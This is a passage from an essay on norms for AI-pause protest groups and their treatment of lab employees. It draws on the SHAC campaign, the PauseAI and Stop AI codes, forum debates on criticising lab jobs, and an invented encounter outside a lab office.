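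SHAC realised that it didn't have to persuade Huntingdon itself, so it put pressure on employees, and then on the banks, insurers, shareholders and suppliers that the company needed, most of which could drop one customer at little cost. SHAC said publicly that it opposed violence, but it published targets' names and addresses, and people acting in support of the campaign went to their homes. Some targets received threats or hoax bombs, and others were falsely accused of child abuse in letters sent to their neighbours. In 2001 attackers beat the company's managing director outside his house.

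The pressure worked for a time. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its support, and Huntingdon had so much trouble finding commercial services that the Bank of England gave it an account and the government arranged its insurance. But the attacks on people also led police and lawmakers to respond much more strongly. In 2009 a court in Winchester sentenced seven people to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail, because the campaign had used threats to make companies cut ties with Huntingdon. Three had pleaded guilty and a jury had convicted the other four.

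In 2006 a New Jersey jury had already convicted the campaign's US branch and six of its members of conspiring to break a law that protects businesses using animals. It also convicted some of them of conspiracy to stalk. Prosecutors relied heavily on what the defendants had published and organised, and didn't have to prove that they had personally vandalised anyone's home. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2009. It accepted that much of the group's website was protected speech, but found that some of it coordinated illegal acts and that the defendants had used earlier attacks to frighten new targets.

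This matters to anyone who wants to publish the names of lab employees and let other people decide how to use them. Saying that a group opposes violence may not protect its organisers if they keep directing supporters to people's homes, know what happens there and use it to frighten the next target. None of the four main AI protest groups is known to have run a campaign like SHAC's, and criticising a named executive for a decision is very different from running one.

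SHAC's campaign didn't close Huntingdon. SHAC shut down in 2014, and the company merged with another and carried on under a new name. A large AI lab has far more money than Huntingdon did, and governments that see AI as vital to their economies and armed forces would have even more reason to rescue it.

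## What norms have been proposed?

Some advocates have ruled out many things that the law allows, such as jeering at an engineer on the way to work. PauseAI has written the most detailed rules. Stop AI has a policy of non-violence but defends breaking the law, and Stop the AI Race promises little beyond peaceful marches. None of the groups' rules explains how to talk to someone who works at a lab. The best advice on that comes from arguments among effective altruists about when to criticise a person's job.

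### What the protest groups require

Under PauseAI's code, protesters promise to obey the law, avoid insults and not provoke others to violence. They also promise to respect people's right to disagree with them and to report threatening behaviour to organisers or the police. Under a rule called "action over doom", PauseAI asks them to concentrate on solutions, because it expects a hopeful atmosphere to encourage others to join.

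The rule on respect covers everyone, but its examples are fellow protesters, police and bystanders. Lab employees are the people a protester is most likely to be rude to, so it would help to mention them. Another rule is that protesters should avoid statements that could damage the movement's reputation. Someone who sees a fellow protester harassing an employee might take this rule as a reason to keep quiet, although the code also requires them to report it.

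PauseAI's second code, which covers all its events and online forums, asks people to criticise ideas rather than people, assume good faith, ask for consent when unsure and "honor a no". Penalties range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban. The code is mainly about how members treat one another, but its rule on refusals works just as well for strangers approached in the street. Neither code mentions employees' homes. The bans on stalking and intimidation would rule out the worst behaviour there, but a plain rule against protesting at homes would be easier to follow.

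In its list of values, PauseAI says it does not "sugarcoat" its message but must be extra careful not to look crazy. These aims conflict when a member believes that AI will probably kill everyone. PauseAI responds by showing that its members know what they are talking about and pointing out that many have technical backgrounds. This lets them keep the frightening claim and explain it calmly.

PauseAI has been less careful about evidence. Its *Organizing a protest* claimed that protests don't backfire unless they are violent. This contradicts the French climate experiment, in which blockades and occupations lost support even though no one was hurt. The claim may still be true of the lawful marches PauseAI organises.

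In its proposal, Stop AI promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. It defends blocking doors by arguing that criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead". After the attack on Sam Altman's house, the group said its leaders were committed to non-violence "in both actions and statements", which also rules out threats.

Goldman reports how the group applied this rule to Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack. Stop AI said he had joined its public forum several months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it also meant nobody learned why he had asked. Moderators who get such a question could give the same answer and then talk to the person privately.

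Stop AI argues for non-violence largely on strategic grounds, citing research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that found peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. *You can't trust violence* notes that this research covered movements for independence or regime change, so it is unclear how well it applies to a campaign for a narrower policy. Its author still expects non-violence to matter even more for AI.

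Advocates who reject violence only for strategic reasons also lose those reasons if they decide that the strategy has failed. Stop AI admits that peaceful civil disobedience may not work, and its co-founder Sam Kirchner renounced non-violence even though the group's members liked to cite Chenoweth's work. Advocates therefore also need the moral reason that hurting people is wrong even when peaceful protest isn't working.

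Stop the AI Race has published much less. It promised that its second San Francisco march would be "peaceful, nonviolent", invited families and dogs, and addressed its demand to three named chief executives. A search found no fuller code. For the first march, it offered anonymous registration, which could help employees who don't want their names on a list, though it wouldn't keep them out of photographs.

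The group also treats lab employees as possible allies. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi invites them to march with the group to City Hall and ask San Francisco's leaders to declare an AI emergency. But a promise of non-violence doesn't restrict what the crowd shouts. Before the July 2026 march, one supporter warned employees to expect calls to quit their jobs and obscene slogans about OpenAI, and suggested coming with colleagues so that attention would fall on all of them instead of one person.

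Groups that break the law can still have strict rules about how to treat people. Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Code* requires respect for everyone, including the government and the police, and forbids verbal as well as physical violence. Members don't wear masks, except during the Covid-19 pandemic, because they hold themselves accountable for their actions. Stop AI could adopt these rules without giving up blockades.

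### The case for considerate activism

When protests for an AI pause were still new, a commenter on an effective altruism forum argued that advocates were confusing public pressure with hostility, and that a campaign can be loud and public while treating its opponents with consideration. The commenter preferred Martin Luther King to Malcolm X, and the animal charity Mercy for Animals to PETA, which is known for provocative stunts.

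The commenter thought that hostility makes everyone tense and less interested in the truth, and that it can lead to spite, retaliation or even violence. It is also hard to undo, because a group that starts by calling engineers murderers will struggle to win back their trust, while a considerate group can become more confrontational later. The commenter wanted organisers to set the tone early because they would have little control over it once the movement grew.

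That last argument is the strongest, since a group of 20 can agree on how to behave much more easily than a crowd of several hundred. King fits the commenter's case less well than the commenter suggested. In 1963, the year of his "I have a dream" speech, he also went to jail during a campaign of sit-ins and marches in Birmingham, Alabama, designed to create a crisis the city could not ignore. He combined a generous tone with confrontational tactics. Advocates can also choose their tone and tactics separately. For example, someone who sits in front of a lab's door can still be courteous to the people trying to get in.

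The organiser whose post prompted the discussion agreed that nice tactics should come first, and hoped they would be enough. But she thought that sometimes only hostility works. In her view, people who say they hate PETA often move towards its position and forget that they ever disagreed. She also wanted advocates to stop treating AI companies' work as a legitimate job and to see it as aggressive and reckless. Violence was the only tactic she ruled out entirely.

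The organiser's reply worried the commenter, who noticed how often she had said that hostility might become necessary. A movement that calls consideration a first step may abandon it as soon as its first few marches fail. The organiser answered that the issue was too important for wishful thinking about what works.

Another participant, an evolutionary psychologist, suggested matching the tone to the audience. He was sharp online with people who mocked the idea of AI risk and gentler with those he considered open-minded. This is sensible, but an advocate standing outside a lab doesn't know which kind of person they are about to meet. It is safer to start gently, because harshness may put off someone who would have listened and little is lost if the person turns out to be hostile.

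### Should advocates ask before criticising someone's job?

In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, forum user Eevee (2023) asked effective altruists (EAs) not to criticise other people's career choices unless those people wanted feedback, but did not object to criticism of organisations. Eevee once overheard someone at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area jokingly accuse a friend of "selling out" by working at a large AI organisation.

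Eevee gave three reasons. First, people take jobs for many reasons, including a sincere belief that a lab has a good plan, and a near stranger can't see how someone weighed those reasons. Second, unsolicited advice tends to annoy people. Third, nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, so it makes sense to cooperate with everyone trying in good faith. Eevee recommended asking people why they chose a job, asking permission before giving an opinion on it, and phrasing advice modestly, as in "doing X works well for me because Y".

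Many readers thought the post defended capabilities work, so Eevee added that it was about safety staff at large labs. The post had a score of −4 in one saved copy. At least one reader removed a downvote after the clarification but still disagreed.

One reader objected to Eevee's post on the grounds that nobody waits for permission to tell a friend not to drive drunk. Eevee's modest phrasing also sounds absurd when the stakes are high, and the reader parodied it by imagining someone who avoids OpenAI out of a personal preference for not ending the world. The reader agreed with the post's title because it seemed plausible that worried people do good at the labs, but thought silence would make no sense if they were just endangering everyone.

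Another reader argued that a person's standing in the community should depend on their career, because most of their effect on the world comes from it. This reader wanted people to say honestly when they thought someone was causing harm, without being nasty or invoking a social consensus. The reader wasn't reassured by job titles either, because a company can use a "safety" label to attract idealistic recruits to work that mainly makes money.

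A third objection was that silence keeps information from employees, who would probably want to know if their friends thought they were doing harm and respected them less for it. The critic also thought open questions reveal too little about whether someone is acting in good faith, and that it helps to state the worry politely and see how they respond. The critic's example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a huge fraud in 2022 after its founder had become one of effective altruism's biggest donors. A norm against questioning people's jobs would have kept FTX's staff from hearing questions they needed to hear.

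Under this pressure Eevee conceded that it is fair to tell safety staff that their approach won't work or that they should consider moving. Eevee still rejected telling them that their choice of employer proves they aren't serious about safety. One reader replied that saying these things is itself criticism, which the title had asked people to avoid. Eevee's narrower rule is easier to defend than the original because it lets an advocate say everything that might change a researcher's mind.

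Two anecdotes in the discussion support Eevee's advice to begin with a question. Someone at a party once scolded Eevee for saying "I work on AI", although Eevee did not work on cutting-edge models. A question would have prevented the unfair accusation. Another participant met an Anthropic developer who worked on capabilities and put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. By asking polite questions, the participant learned that the developer had apparently given safety little thought, which was worth criticising.

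### Staying friends with someone at a lab

The debate about stigma under Nate Soares's essay left a practical problem unsolved for people who already have friends at labs and may want to take a firm moral stand without ending every friendship. A search found no guide to doing this, but a few people have suggested parts of one.

In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush describes a conversation with a lab researcher whom others had called evil. Lovkush sympathised, and proposed that researchers publish their red lines, the actions by a company or its models that would make them leave. The researcher expected people to copy out a standard statement that committed them to nothing. Lovkush then suggested that researchers post every six months to say they had reflected on the risks and decided to stay or leave.

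A reply to Holly Elmore's post *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* added "yellow lines", which would make an employee seriously consider leaving before a red line was crossed. Such lines could help friends as well as the public. A friend who objects to the job could say so once, clearly, ask what would change the employee's mind, and then leave the subject alone until a yellow line was crossed. The friend could then be open about disapproving without making the employee defend the same decision repeatedly.

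This arrangement needs lines that both people can recognise. They would probably argue each time about whether the company had become reckless, but they could usually agree on whether it had released a model that failed its own safety test. The arrangement also won't satisfy someone who believes the employee has already crossed the line, such as Elmore, who objected in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* to letting lab employees feel "included in safety work".

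### Where the norms agree and conflict

The table lists the main proposals. "Agreed" means the protest groups broadly share a norm, even if some have not written it down.

| What it governs | Norm and who proposes it | Reason | Strongest objection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Never use or threaten it: all four groups | It harms people and discredits the cause | A written rule didn't restrain Kirchner | Agreed |
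| Lawbreaking | Obey the law: PauseAI. Block doors peacefully: Stop AI | Lawful protest is open to more people; blockades show urgency | Companies can ignore lawful protest; blockades can cost public support | Divided |
| Place | March past company offices: Stop The AI Race | The demand reaches the company in public | Staff may feel watched by colleagues | Agreed for offices; little written about homes |
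| Consent | Ask before giving feedback: Eevee. Honour a no: PauseAI | Unwanted advice annoys people and may rest on a wrong guess | Nobody asks permission to stop a drunk driver | Divided |
| Honesty | Say what you believe without softening it: PauseAI, Soares | Listeners notice embarrassment and copy it | Extreme claims can make the speaker easy to dismiss | Agreed |
| Naming people | Criticise ideas, not people: PauseAI. Denounce lab staff: Miller | People can change their work more easily than their character; Miller thinks blame needs a human target | Ideas don't build models, people do; denunciation also hits people with little power | Divided |
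| Tone | Start considerately: the forum commenter | It is easier to become harsher later than gentler | Hostility sometimes works when nothing else does | Divided on when to stop |
| A way out | Help people who quit: Elmore. Welcome them after they expose their employer: Miller | People need somewhere to go | Miller's conditions exclude anyone who leaves quietly | Agreed on a way out, divided on its terms |

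The groups all want to speak plainly, but they agree less about honesty than this suggests. Stop AI put the risk of extinction above 99%, and one of its own organisers thought the group had presented that figure badly. A useful additional norm would be for advocates to say how confident they are and why. Advocates with estimates of 10% and 90% could then be equally honest without having to agree on a number.

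### A constructed example

The following invented encounter shows how the norms might work when an advocate meets a safety researcher outside an office. Such conversations are hard to start. At a 2026 protest against military AI, a Platformer reporter watched people who were probably OpenAI employees come and go, "studiously avoiding eye contact" (*Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*).

The advocate stands on the public pavement, a few steps to one side of the door, so that nobody has to squeeze past. A woman comes out and glances at the leaflets. The advocate says, "I'm with a group that wants labs to pause. Do you have two minutes?" Standing aside follows the norm on place, and asking for her time follows the norm on consent. Stating the group's aim follows the norm on honesty. Pretending to do a survey would get more people to stop, but the advocate would lose their trust as soon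 as the real subject came up.

The woman stops and says that she works on safety. The advocate follows Eevee's advice and asks why she chose to do that inside a lab. She replies that she needs access to the newest models to find out what is wrong with them. The advocate asks whether she would mind hearing a worry about that, and she says to go ahead.

The advocate says, "I think the company would release a model even if you found something serious, and your work would make it look safe. What would make you leave?" Here the advocate puts honesty ahead of politeness, as Eevee's critics wanted, and asks the researcher for a red line. The advocate condemns what the company might do and describes a real danger in her job, without claiming to know her motives.

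The employee looks back at the door and says she would rather not discuss it here. The advocate says, "Of course, thanks for stopping," and doesn't ask again or follow her, as PauseAI's rule about honouring a no requires. She may have a manager behind her or a confidentiality agreement, and she doesn't owe a stranger an explanation.

At the end of the conversation, the advocate offers the employee a leaflet with a phone number and says she can call if she ever wants to talk elsewhere, including about other jobs. This follows the norm on providing a way out. Afterwards, the advocate records that one person stopped for about two minutes, but leaves out her name, appearance and team, because the norm on naming people also covers notes that could leak.

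The norms would conflict if she had refused earlier, when the advocate asked to share a worry. Under Eevee's rule, the advocate would end the conversation there. The reader who compared lab work to drunk driving might want the advocate to share the worry anyway. But a drunk driver may kill someone within minutes, and one sentence might prevent it. The researcher will still have her job tomorrow, has probably heard the argument before, and can read it on the leaflet or a protest sign. The advocate therefore loses very little by honouring her refusal, and she may still talk to the next person who asks.

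### Does civility protect the powerful?

Some advocates think this courtesy is part of the problem. If labs are risking billions of lives without permission, it seems backwards to expect their critics to ask permission to object. Courtesy can also undermine the warning. Listeners may conclude from a mild tone that the danger isn't real, because someone who believed a building was about to burn down wouldn't wait for a convenient moment to mention it.

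In *Agrippa's Shortform*, Agrippa complained about how readily effective altruists are polite to capabilities researchers. Agrippa compared it to hearing that someone does gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and answering "that sounds neat". Such politeness is just small talk in most settings, but among people who think capabilities research could end the world, it leads the researcher to believe that nobody there is seriously worried.

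In *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period*, Elmore says she thinks the greatest harm of lab jobs is that they keep people in the community from speaking out. Some have signed confidentiality agreements. Others want a lab to hire them one day, hope to cooperate with its staff or defer to their friends. People who stay silent for these reasons can easily use a norm of politeness as an excuse.

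Martin Luther King Jr. made the best-known version of this complaint in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail". He was more disappointed in white moderates, who agreed with his goals but objected to his methods and timing, than in open opponents. People who benefit from the status quo can always call a protest premature or impolite. A lab whose valuation depends on its next model has a similar interest in keeping the discussion calm and without a conclusion.

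One contributor to *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable* suggested that outrage and a sense of betrayal may serve a movement better than despair, because despairing people wait passively while angry people rally others. PauseAI's "action over doom" rule also opposes despair, but it recommends hope instead of anger.

The complaint is stronger against rules that limit what advocates may say than against rules about how they treat their listeners. Eevee's original request was a limit on what they may say, since it would have kept a widespread moral judgement from the people it concerned. Rules about treatment still let advocates convey alarm, because a sentence such as "I think your company may kill my children" is alarming even when said quietly.

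The balance of power in a particular conversation also matters. A chief executive can ignore a crowd, call a press conference or leave through another door. A junior researcher facing five protesters alone has none of these options, and the protesters may be the more intimidating side. They can be courteous to her and still criticise the executives by name on camera.

Some rules of courtesy suit individuals better than companies. For example, assuming good faith is reasonable with a researcher the advocate has just met. But a company that has broken a published safety promise has given people a reason to doubt it, and advocates who still assume its good faith are ignoring that evidence in order to be polite.
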